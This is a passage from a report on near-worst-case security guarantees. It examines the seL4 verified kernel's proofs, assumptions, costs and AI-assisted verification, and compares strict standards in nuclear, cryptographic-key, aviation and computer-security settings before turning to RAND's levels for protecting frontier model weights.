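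The binary check has been hard to keep up. In the minutes of the seL4 Foundation's technical committee, *tsc meeting 2023 09 12* (2023), one member argued that the check could no longer be allowed to block releases, and another thought losing it would be "really bad". The Foundation has since paid for work to strengthen and extend the tools.

### One system call at three levels

A program with nothing urgent to do can make a system call named Yield, which gives up its turn on the processor. The kernel then has to choose another thread (a running program or part of one) to run.

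In the 2009 abstract specification, the kernel may pick any thread that is ready to run, or it may leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, the kernel keeps a queue of threads for each priority and searches from the highest priority down. It removes any thread that turns out not to be ready, switches to the first one that is, and goes idle only if it finds none. In the C code, each queue is a chain of memory addresses that link one thread to the next.

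The queues repeat information that each thread's own record already holds, so the proof has to show that the two always agree and that every link leads to a real thread. Facts like these that must be true before and after every call are called invariants. They take a lot of work to prove because any other part of the kernel might break them. For example, a call that deletes a thread must not leave a queue pointing at the memory where the thread used to be. The team proved more than 150 invariants.

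The proof shows that no program can make the kernel crash, loop forever or jump to a nonexistent thread by calling Yield, whatever the program does beforehand. A kernel that always idled would also satisfy the abstract specification, which permits idling, but the executable specification rules this out. Even the executable specification lets a busy high-priority thread keep a low-priority one waiting forever, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the low-priority thread will run. Klein and colleagues accept that a specification may not describe what users expect, but argue that mistakes are easier to find in it than in the code because it is shorter and simpler.

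### Keeping programs apart

A kernel can meet its specification and still be insecure, since the specification could allow programs to read each other's memory. In seL4, a program can use an object such as a page of memory only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable ticket that names the object and lists what the holder may do with it. Further theorems establish that a program cannot change data (integrity) or learn information (confidentiality) unless its capabilities allow it.

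One way to understand confidentiality is to compare two runs of the system that start out identical except for a secret in one program's memory. If another program has no authorised route to the secret, everything it can observe should be the same in both runs.

Refinement alone does not guarantee confidentiality. Suppose a kernel ran thread A after every Yield when a secret bit was 0, and thread B when it was 1. Both choices satisfy the abstract specification of Yield, but anyone who saw which thread ran would learn the bit. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the confidentiality theorem therefore covers only groups of programs that take turns under a separate scheduler, not arbitrary pairs of threads.

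The theorems also depend on how engineers configure the system. If they give two programs write access to each other's memory, a correct kernel will allow those writes, and the programs will not be isolated. For some versions of seL4, a verified start-up program reads a description of which programs may access which resources and assigns capabilities to match.

Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two classified networks, one at a time, and must let no information pass between them. Routing the traffic requires a full copy of Linux, with around a million lines of code that nobody can verify. When the user switches networks, a small manager program destroys that copy, wipes the network cards and starts a fresh copy with access only to the other network. Even if an attacker completely controls the Linux copies,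 the manager, at about 2,000 lines of C, is the only program above the kernel that has to behave correctly. The manager and kernel together are roughly a hundredth of the size of one Linux copy.

### What the proof assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the theorems depend on. The table adds the specification to these, because a proof cannot show that the specification describes what people wanted.

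| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written Arm assembly code are correct | One program's data could remain in the processor when the next program starts |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel could begin in a state that the proof never considered |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables properly | The kernel could crash or use out-of-date addresses |
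| Devices that access memory directly behave properly | A network card could overwrite the kernel |
| The hardware works as its formal model predicts | A faulty or tampered chip could ignore the kernel's decisions |
| The specification describes what users need | The kernel could faithfully do the wrong thing |

Relying on the proof also means assuming that its underlying logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked it correctly. The Foundation considers both assumptions very unlikely to fail. Isabelle accepts a proof only if a small core program has approved each step, and a separate checker can examine the result.

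The Foundation reports no defects in verified code since the team completed the correctness proof in 2009, but small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. Because the same developers wrote both, their skill alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The Foundation is judging its own product, but a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, by generating programs and checking its output for mistakes. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find any.

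In July 2026 an assumption about caches failed, affecting users of verified kernels. A program with enough authority could crash the kernel by setting up a page of memory, removing the table that located it, and then asking the kernel to clean the cache for that page. The fault was in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors except those using the processor's virtual-machine mode. The seL4 Foundation rated it critical, although the two main toolkits for building seL4 systems did not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it.

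The fault did not make any theorem wrong, because the proof had assumed that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour. It could still stop a machine. The seL4 Foundation argues that stating the assumptions exactly leaves only a few small pieces to check before trusting a system. Those pieces are the right place to look, but experts had reviewed them by hand for years without finding the fault.

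For release 17.0.0, the developers then audited the code in verified versions that the proof does not cover. In *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems the release fixed.

### Spectre and timing channels

The confidentiality theorem has a larger gap. It assumes that the formal model of the hardware includes every way information can travel, which the seL4 Foundation acknowledges is false. The proof covers places where the kernel stores data, but not timing channels, through which a program can learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

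Security researchers published a serious example, called Spectre, in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched along the way may still be in the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. An attacker can trick the processor into guessing wrongly and fetching data from an address that depends on a secret. The attacker then times its own memory accesses. A fast access reveals which address is in the cache, and therefore part of the secret.

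Spectre did not contradict the confidentiality theorem, because the processor was leaking information through its cache and speculative execution, and the model includes neither. In April 2018, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* announced defences for Intel-type processors against Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown. For timing leaks, the chance that the assumption is false is effectively one, so the theorem places no limit on them.

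A group at UNSW Sydney is trying to extend the guarantee with time protection. With this, the kernel divides or clears the hardware that programs share whenever it switches between security domains, and makes each switch take a fixed time, so that an attacker has no leftover traces to measure. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Rob Sison reports progress over two years but no finished proof. The group had to rethink part of its method because the changes kept breaking the existing correctness proofs.

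Sison's group has also built mechanisms for one domain to send data to another without a timing channel in the reverse direction. This would be a software counterpart to the data diode, but without the diode's simple physical basis. Time protection depends on knowing every shared part of a processor that can affect timing, and manufacturers do not disclose all of them.

### Bugs found by testing and by proof

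Student projects and an attempt to run seL4 on a second type of processor uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144, bringing the total to about one defect for every 54 lines.

Most of the 144 mistakes were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For example, one type of hardware returns 0xFF to signal that no device needs attention. The code handled this correctly almost everywhere, but in one place it checked for zero instead. Klein and colleagues report that many of these small errors could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

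The figures show that many obvious faults had gone unnoticed in ordinary use. They don't show that testing finds only a tenth of bugs, because nobody had run a full test campaign before the proof began. The team had found the deeper errors earlier, when it compared the two specifications. That work led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and roughly half of these changes fixed errors in the design or its algorithms.

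### What the proof cost

Published figures range from 11 to 25 person-years, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Klein and colleagues | All proof work, including new tools and research | 20 |
| Klein | The kernel verification itself | About 12 |
| Klein | The whole project, including models that the team later dropped | About 25 |
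| Trustworthy Systems | Design, documentation, programming and verification | About 25 |

The last row comes from *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4. According to the page, the 2009 proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C because it left out the start-up code. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line it verified. By 2015 the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines as the team added features and theorems.

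Klein puts the cost at about $700 per line of code for the whole project, which comes to roughly $6 million, and at less than $350 per line for the kernel verification alone. He estimates that the same team could repeat the work for about $230 per line.

Claims that the proof is cheaper than conventional certification need qualification. The usual comparison is with the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, which the 2009 paper puts at $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4. Klein and Trustworthy Systems both put it at $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. The proof is cheaper at either figure, but at the lower one the saving on the whole project is less than a third. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because a certifier examines more than the code and looks mainly at security rather than full correctness.

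Every later change to the kernel requires work on the proof. One new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Another feature, which let a program reply more efficiently to a message, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a year of one person's time to verify. It created and deleted capabilities in the middle of other operations, which broke many existing invariants. Developers who want to keep the guarantee therefore have a strong reason to avoid changing the kernel and to add features outside it.

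### Attacks on a helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Trustworthy Systems worked with Collins Aerospace, Boeing, Galois and the University of Minnesota to install the kernel in autonomous air and ground vehicles.

The best-known trial, in 2015, involved Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team started with access to one part of the aircraft's computer system and had six weeks to break into the flight controls, but failed. A real attacker would first have to gain that initial access.

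The trial tested a claim of practical importance, that an intruder in one program cannot spread to the others. But it covered one team, one design and six weeks, so it cannot rule out an attack the team did not think of. The programme also developed safer programming languages and design tools, so it is hard to say how much of the protection came from seL4. A kernel also cannot prevent attacks that stay outside the computer, such as jamming the radio.

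### More than official schemes demand

Even the highest Common Criteria level, EAL7, does not require a proof that extends to the code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* adds that the standard requires formal models only at its top two levels. The seL4 proofs exceed these requirements only in the part of the standard on development. Evaluators also examine five other areas, including testing and how the maker maintains the product once it is in use.

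The international standard for road vehicles is less demanding. At its strictest level it recommends formal verification, but developers can satisfy that recommendation by testing the code against a formally written specification.

European rules may give formal proof more weight. June Andronick, who heads both the seL4 Foundation and the verification company Proofcraft, proposed adding proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality to the operating-system standard under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The drafters had accepted all three by September 2026, although the standard was not yet final. Without these additions, according to Andronick, the maker of a verified kernel would have had to pay for weaker evidence as well, such as a scan for memory errors that the proof already rules out. Her example is sound, though her company sells verification and stands to gain from the change.

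### Which versions have proofs

seL4 runs on several types of processor, and each needs its own proofs. The kernel can also run with different features switched on, and a proof for one combination does not carry over to another. At one time, only the version for a single 32-bit Arm chip had the full set of proofs, according to Open Secura's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation*. Coverage has since widened, and Proofcraft (2026) announced in August 2026 that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was complete.

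| Version | State of the proofs in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Correctness, integrity and confidentiality |
| 64-bit Arm | Correctness (2024), integrity (2025) and confidentiality (2026); work on system start-up has begun |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Correctness (2020), extended in 2026 to a version with tighter control over processor time |
| 64-bit Intel | Some versions verified, but not those that use the processor's support for virtual machines |
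| Several processor cores sharing one kernel | Unverified |

The unverified versions of seL4 have had serious flaws. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash in Intel versions with virtual-machine support that had been present since version 4.0.0. In July 2026 the developers fixed another flaw in the same feature that let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it together run arbitrary code inside the kernel. A product can therefore truthfully advertise that it uses seL4 even if the proof doesn't cover the version it runs.

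The lack of a multicore proof is a serious limitation, because almost every modern computer has several cores. Code is much harder to verify when several cores can run it at once, since each may change data that another is using. At present, a lock makes the cores take turns entering the kernel. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports that this lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations, and proposes running a separate kernel on each core. Each kernel would work much like the single-core version, but engineers would still have to show that the kernels divide the machine's memory correctly. Riverside Research has a prototype in which a single kernel runs on one core and schedules programs on the others.

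### Proofs written by AI

Language models can now write many of the proof steps that took the seL4 team years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports a system that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% in earlier work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6% on a different set of theorems. Its system combines a specially trained model with conventional proof tools that repair the model's mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two general-purpose models from late 2025, failed to prove an seL4 theorem that human experts prove in three steps.

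These scores don't show how much work AI would save, because the theorems already had proofs, and somebody had already worked out the right statements and the invariants behind them. In 2009, establishing invariants took 80% of the effort of connecting the two specifications. That work includes finding the invariants as well as proving them, so an AI system that can prove a well-chosen invariant has done only part of it.

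A better test starts with unverified code. Galois' *High Voltage* describes such an attempt, which RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded. Galois and Math, Inc. aim to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up connections for WireGuard, a widely used encryption program. At seL4's rate of about 12 person-years for 8,700 lines, this would take one person roughly 20 months, but they hope to finish in days or weeks. They promise either a completed proof or an account of what prevented one, but have reported neither so far.

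*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify key security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal, down to the machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than 30 times as many as the seL4 team had written by 2009. According to a Punjabi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026), the researchers said the work took four weeks and would normally take expert teams years. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that each altered version was insecure.

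This is strong evidence that AI has reduced the time needed to verify some kinds of software, but weaker evidence about total cost, because the four-week figure does not include the price of computing. It also does not show that AI could verify a new kernel as easily, because a kernel has to keep its invariants true while untrusted programs make requests in any order. People still have to check what the agents proved. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, and an error there could make a valid proof meaningless.

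As proofs become easier to produce, the program that checks them also becomes more important. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe using AI to verify cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. They argue that AI "cannot compromise soundness" because the core of Lean, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle, checks every proof. This is true only if the core has no exploitable bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on flaws in the core that could have caused it to accept a false proof.

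de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws. Lean, which he created, now comes with four additional checkers, so that users can test a proof with several programs that are unlikely to share a bug. AI wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The official Lean checker, whose flaws had prompted the work, checked that proof.

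## What justifies the stricter standard

The guarantees in all four settings impose heavy burdens. The Air Force keeps two officers on duty where one could follow the procedure, guards hold back messages that are probably harmless, and seL4's developers once spent a year verifying a change to less than 5% of the code. The Department of Defense, in its 2024 instruction on nuclear surety, justifies special protection for nuclear weapons by citing their political and military importance, their destructive power and the possible consequences of an incident. Those reasons explain why officials take great care, but not why their precautions should cover every attack in a class when aircraft makers, whose mistakes can also kill people, are allowed to work with averages.

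### Seven features

Three features of a system would justify a near-worst-case guarantee:

- One failure causes a loss that people cannot tolerate or undo.
- A capable attacker looks for the weakest route.
- Failures may stay hidden, or happen too rarely for anyone to learn from them.

Four more make the guarantee attainable:

- Someone can state the protected property exactly.
- The protected core is small and changes slowly.
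- The owner controls the surroundings and can refuse to add functions.
- Someone will pay without needing a market for the product.

Each feature that justifies the stricter standard supports a different part of the guarantee. The irreversibility of a loss justifies a tiny ε, the permitted chance of failure. A firm can tolerate an occasional infected laptop because it can clean the machine in a few hours, but nobody can undo the damage from a nuclear detonation.

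When a system faces an attacker, its worst-case failure rate matters more than its average. Someone who discovers the one kind of file that a mail filter always lets through will send only that kind, however low the filter's average failure rate. The guarantee therefore has to hold "for every attack" in the class.

When failures are hidden or very rare, an organization can't rely on counting them to judge whether a system is secure. A navy may not know that a spy is copying its keys, for example, so its confidence has to come from the system's design and procedures.

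A stricter standard helps only if someone can deliver the guarantee. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of US military computer security, reports that in the early 1970s, teams the military sent to break into its shared computers always succeeded, even after programmers had spent millions of dollars closing the holes that earlier teams had found. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, pointed out that even a failed break-in might mean only that the testers lacked skill or imagination. He wanted designers to put the security functions into a small kernel and check it against a mathematical definition of security. An evaluator could then check only whether the kernel implemented the definition, instead of working through a nearly endless list of possible attacks.

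A small core is also easier to protect from sabotage by its own builders. When the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) later developed such a kernel, it kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network, which no company could do while building a whole commercial operating system.

An exact definition of security can still be the wrong one. Schell's programme used the Bell-LaPadula rules, which keep programs from reading above their classification or writing below it. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that responded to any request by downgrading everything to the lowest classification. He claimed that the central Bell-LaPadula theorem held for System Z, even though the system protected nothing. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the rules, but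 the example shows why someone has to judge the definition as well as the proof.

If a system needs a guarantee but lacks what it would take to provide one, its owner can make failures less harmful, decline to run the system, or openly accept the remaining risk. A strict rule would mostly lead to waivers in such cases.

### The four settings compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Keys to classified communications | Cross-domain guards | Systems built on seL4 |
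|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable, irreversible loss | Yes: nobody can undo a detonation | Mostly: a new key protects future messages but not recorded ones | Often: nobody can recall a copied secret, though many secrets are minor | Depends on use: a crash matters more in a helicopter than on a test bench |
| Capable attacker | Yes for theft and misuse, no for accidents | Yes: foreign intelligence services recruit custodians | Yes: spies may already control software on the secret side | Assumed: the proof covers malicious programs |
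| Hidden or very rare failure | Very rare: no US accident has produced a nuclear detonation | Hidden: John Walker sold keys for about 18 years | Hidden: a covert channel can leave the log clean | Partly: users notice a crash but may not notice a leak |
| Exact property | Yes for accidents; less so for misuse, since an authorised order can be reckless | Yes: no unauthorised person holds a copy | Partly: a format is exact, but "reveals a secret" is not | Yes: the specification is mathematical |
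| Small, slow-changing core | Yes inside the weapon, no for the command network of about 250 systems | Partly: a key is tiny, but a hundred stations may hold it | Partly: filters can be simple, but file formats and attacks keep changing | Yes: 8,700 lines of C in 2009 |
| Control of surroundings and functions | Mostly: guards and no-lone zones, but the weapon must stay usable | Mostly: safes and two custodians, with exceptions in the field | Partly: a guard can reject a file, but users may turn to discs | Partly: drivers stay outside the kernel, but the owner cannot inspect the whole processor |
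| Payment without a market | Yes: the government pays | Yes: the government pays | Mostly: vendors build for government buyers | Partly: sponsors fund proofs, but product makers must choose to use them |

The entries are judgements, and a reader could move several of them by a step, but two patterns would remain. Guards have good reasons for strictness but score poorly on what makes it attainable, and they are also the equipment that officials seem to keep in service below the standard most often. seL4 shows the reverse pattern. The kernel was small enough to prove correct, so its developers did so without first showing that a kernel fault would be intolerable to any particular user. In practice, the strictness of a standard may depend as much on what people can achieve as on what they need.

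All four settings are strict, so comparing them with one another cannot show which features matter. That requires cases where some are missing.

### Civil aviation has a strict limit and no attacker

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, says that a failure that would kill several people should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit is higher for less harmful failures: about one in 10 million for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

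The one-in-a-billion figure came from the accident record. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of past accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours. Those who set the target wanted an improvement, so they allowed less than one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They assumed that a typical large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, which left each one with:

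1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Carl Walske had set the nuclear limits in much the same way, by dividing a tolerable total. Neither derivation compares the cost of extra safety with the value of the lives it would save.

This analysis excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, and the FAA measures an average. Manufacturers divide the number of failures they predict over the life of every aircraft of a type by the hours those aircraft will fly. A failure that needs a rare combination of weather and switch settings adds very little to that average, but a saboteur who could produce the combination would cause the failure on demand. Crashes are also hard to hide, and investigators learn from the wreckage. In this analysis, aviation has a severe loss and a tiny ε, but no attacker to make the average misleading.

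One FAA rule is based on the worst case: no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer believes it to be. If the manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one, so the rule covers common-cause failures too. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to occur. Engineers therefore plan for the worst case when they distrust their own estimates, not only when they face an attacker.

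Even here, manufacturers must eliminate dangerous hidden failures only as far as is practical. For those that remain, the FAA limits how long they can go unnoticed. The failure rate multiplied by the time between checks should not exceed one in 1,000, so a backup valve that fails silently once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. The FAA also considers it infeasible to put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If a warning is recognisable and the response isn't too demanding, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Any error in that assumption would add risk that the calculation leaves out.

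When passengers became possible attackers, engineers changed their methods. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that some versions of the Boeing 777 physically connected the seats' entertainment units to flight-critical computers. The developers then borrowed a technique from military computer security and had teams try to break through the barriers between programs in the flight-control software.

### The Orange Book had few buyers

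In the 1970s and 1980s the US military had all three reasons for wanting highly secure computers, but bought very few. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson reported that no existing computer could safely hold secrets while serving users who lacked clearance to see them. The panel estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme to end it.

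The Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. To reach A1, the highest class, a manufacturer had to prove that the system's design met a formal security policy, but not that the code matched the design. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) lists the 76 evaluations that government teams completed from 1984 to 1998. Four were at A1, and 60 were in two much lower classes.

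Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 system, originally sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with the class below, and Honeywell aimed for the lower class.

DEC began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. A research prototype was running by 1984, but full field tests did not begin until late 1989. By then the hardware was ageing, the kernel could not connect to Ethernet, and customers were replacing shared computers with workstations. Export controls would have made sales difficult even within NATO. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because he did not believe the market would ever repay further work. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. The kernel did well in its field test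 and its developers expected an A1 rating, although they had not finished the formal specification.

The missing features explain much of this. The VAX kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, far more than seL4 has lines of C. Computers also changed faster than evaluators could examine them. Manufacturers needed a market, because the Pentagon wanted industry to build secure systems as ordinary products instead of under military contract. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a Defense Department network, had a defined military use and reached A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Autodin II, an earlier secure network, had a military contract, but the department cancelled it in 1982 after it had fallen two and a half years behind schedule.

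Another explanation, less favorable to the standard, is that buyers may have decided they could tolerate some leaks. Government tenders would appear to demand strong security, and officials would then weaken the requirement. In an experiment with military messages, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system based on the Bell-LaPadula rules was almost unusable. If the buyers were right about their own data, the loss was tolerable and the weak demand was no mistake. But they may have underestimated leaks they could not see, and we cannot tell from sales figures whether they did.

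Later experience made governments doubt the whole approach. Lipner writes that by the late 1990s evaluated products had proved no safer under attack than unevaluated ones, and that in 2014 the US evaluation scheme concluded that broad examinations of operating systems were not worth their cost. Most of the evaluated products were in the lower classes, so this is poor evidence about A1.

### Hospitals and power grids

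Hospitals and electricity companies do not generally have to show that their whole networks would withstand every attack in a stated class, even though hospital computer failures can kill patients and capable attackers target essential services. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

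Part of the reason is that these failures are usually visible, and people can limit the damage. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours by operating switches by hand, and hospital staff can use paper records for a time. But a hospital cannot reverse a death, so the ability to recover does not fully justify the looser standard.

The larger obstacles concern whether a hospital could meet the stricter standard at all. No one can specify "the patient receives the right treatment" as a property of a computer network. A large hospital also runs thousands of devices from many manufacturers and replaces some of them every month. Most importantly, a hospital has no safe default. A guard can block a file it cannot verify, and the sender waits, but a hospital system that blocks a doctor it cannot verify from seeing a patient's allergies may cause the death it was meant to prevent.

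MacKenzie and Pottinger found that civilian agencies and companies rejected formally verified systems in the 1980s because they did not believe they faced the same threat as the military. State attacks on power grids have since weakened that reason. The looser standard now depends more on what hospitals and utilities can achieve than on what their patients and customers need, so its use does not show that those people have enough protection. The stricter standard is more realistic for small parts of these systems, such as a relay that disconnects a generator before it damages itself, regardless of the control software's commands.

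### Strictness and cost-benefit reasoning

Strict rules are sometimes described as a refusal to count costs, but a large enough loss can justify them on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. The yearly value of a protective measure is the loss it helps to avoid, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of that loss. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly chance of failure from one in 10,000 to one in a million. If a failure would cost $1 trillion, the measure is worth:

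$1,000,000,000,000 × (1/10,000 − 1/1,000,000) = $99 million a year

If a failure would cost $10 million, the same improvement is worth:

$10,000,000 × (1/10,000 − 1/1,000,000) = $990 a year

An official weighing costs against benefits would therefore spend heavily to protect the first system and leave the second alone. The Anderson panel reasoned this way when it compared an $8 million programme with losses of $100 million a year.

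The official can also use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. Cutting the chance further, from one in a million to one in a billion, is worth just under $1 million a year even when the loss is $1 trillion. Under a rule that ignored cost, the official would have to pay any sum for that improvement, and then for the next one. The United States does not follow such a rule for nuclear accidents. The only certain way to prevent an accidental detonation is to have no weapons, and the government has decided that having them is worth some risk.

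A floor is a compromise between these approaches. Let C(p) be the yearly cost of holding the chance of failure at p, and let L be the loss from a failure. Someone who optimises chooses the p that makes this total as small as possible:

C(p) + p × L

An owner bound by a floor must first ensure that p ≤ ε, and may optimise only among the designs that meet this limit. The two methods give the same answer when the optimal p without the floor is already below ε. Otherwise, the owner must spend more than the calculation supports or shut the system down.

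An owner might reasonably accept that obligation because nobody knows p very well. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would eliminate one way of causing a $1 trillion loss. If the yearly chance of that loss is one in a million, the safeguard is worth $1 million a year and the owner should reject it. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $100 million and the owner should buy it. Tests can rarely tell such small chances apart, so the decision depends on a guess, often by someone with a deadline. A floor set in advance is harder to argue away, and it also helps when the people who save money or time would not suffer most of the loss. A unit that skips a check on its keys saves an hour immediately, but a theft of those keys would expose every station that shares them.

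However, uncertainty about p also weakens any floor stated as a probability, because nobody can confirm that a system meets it. Inspectors can more easily check that two people are present, that a weapon has two stronglinks, or that no single part's failure can bring down an aircraft. These rules stand in for probabilities that nobody can measure, and they may be stricter or looser than the danger warrants. A floor that is too high also reduces safety, because money that engineers spend on a one-in-a-billion danger is not available for a likelier one.

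### Trade-offs in the strict settings

Official nuclear documents describe minimum safety requirements, with trade-offs allowed beyond them. The Department of Defense handbook says all US warheads meet the numerical limits on accidental detonation, but not every type has every available safety feature, because designers weigh those features against performance. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire, but it is heavier and bulkier than conventional explosive, so some weapons don't use it. Designers can also surround a weapon's plutonium core with a barrier that contains the plutonium if it melts in a fire.

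Both features help to prevent contamination like that at Palomares and Thule. Designers must meet the three numerical limits on accidental nuclear explosions, but those limits do not cover contamination, so designers may accept more risk of it in return for a lighter weapon.

The 2024 instruction is similar. It calls the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons "of paramount importance" and forbids departures from established procedures except in an emergency. But the Department of Defense tells its staff to choose layers of protection through risk analysis. They must add advanced safety and security technology to the "maximum extent practical", and only when "consistent with operational feasibility". The department treats the four surety standards as the foundation and adds further protection where practical.

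The other settings also make exceptions. Headquarters could waive two-person integrity for keys, and officials can keep a guard in service after it falls below the current requirements. seL4's developers debated whether to issue releases without the check on the machine code. Designers of secure operating systems in the 1970s found that closing every covert channel would slow the computer too much. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote one influential team that settled for reducing the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

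These examples show that cost matters even in strict settings, but fewer people there have the authority to accept a risk because of it. A company's security manager can usually decide alone, and on the same day, that a precaution is too expensive. Accepting a grave nuclear risk or a substandard guard requires a senior official's approval, often with written reasons.

### The influence of institutions

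A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it explains why the rules exist. Agencies may be strict because they have a tradition of secrecy, money to spend and authority to protect. MacKenzie and Pottinger provide good evidence for this view. The National Security Agency (NSA) inherited a tradition of protecting communications dating from the First World War. Its experts decided what equipment the government needed, gave companies detailed instructions and classified the results. Computer security developed later, among academics who wanted to publish. Some of them asked why anyone should keep the details of a system secret after proving it secure.

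In 1980 Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, proposed that a civilian standards agency host a new centre for evaluating computers. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." He then offered to put the centre inside the NSA, which he had already arranged with Walker's superior. Rivalry between agencies therefore helped decide who would run the Orange Book evaluations.

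Professional background and national preferences also influenced what people meant by a guarantee. The NSA's cipher specialists accepted an extremely small chance that an enemy would break a code. Computer security researchers wanted systems that nobody could penetrate, until covert channels forced them to settle for less. The US Orange Book gave its best ratings only to systems that combined many security functions with strong evidence, while European governments wanted to be able to certify a simple device to a high standard.

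But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because strict standards also exist in the open. The FAA publishes its limits, anyone can download seL4's proofs, and ICANN invites outsiders to watch its staff use the internet's root key. Rich and secretive institutions also did not reliably choose strict standards. The Pentagon left thousands of older nuclear weapons in service for years after engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had judged them inadequate, and military buyers turned down the most secure computers built for them.

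The features better explain what strict rules contain. For example, regulators mostly accept average performance where there is no attacker, and custodians have to watch each other where a theft would leave no trace. Institutions better explain when the rules are adopted and how often people waive them. Navy custodians could photograph keys long before Walker's arrest, yet the Navy seems to have introduced two-person integrity only afterwards.

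If officials adopted a rule partly to protect their budget or win a quarrel, the rule may still be sound, but its existence is weaker evidence that anyone needs it. A company cannot justify a two-person rule for its servers by pointing out that the Air Force has one for warheads. Anyone who wants to apply the stricter standard to a new technology, including frontier AI, has to show that the technology has the features that justify it.

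## Protecting frontier model weights against state attackers

A model's weights, the learned numbers that training produces, are the part of frontier AI most like a cryptographic key. Anyone who copies them can run the model if they have suitable chips and know its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. The research organisation RAND (2024), whose report on weight security supplied the vocabulary for later proposals, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief therefore avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The developer also can no longer monitor or restrict what the thief does with it.

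### Five levels of attacker

RAND defines its five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand, not by a list of equipment.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
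| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
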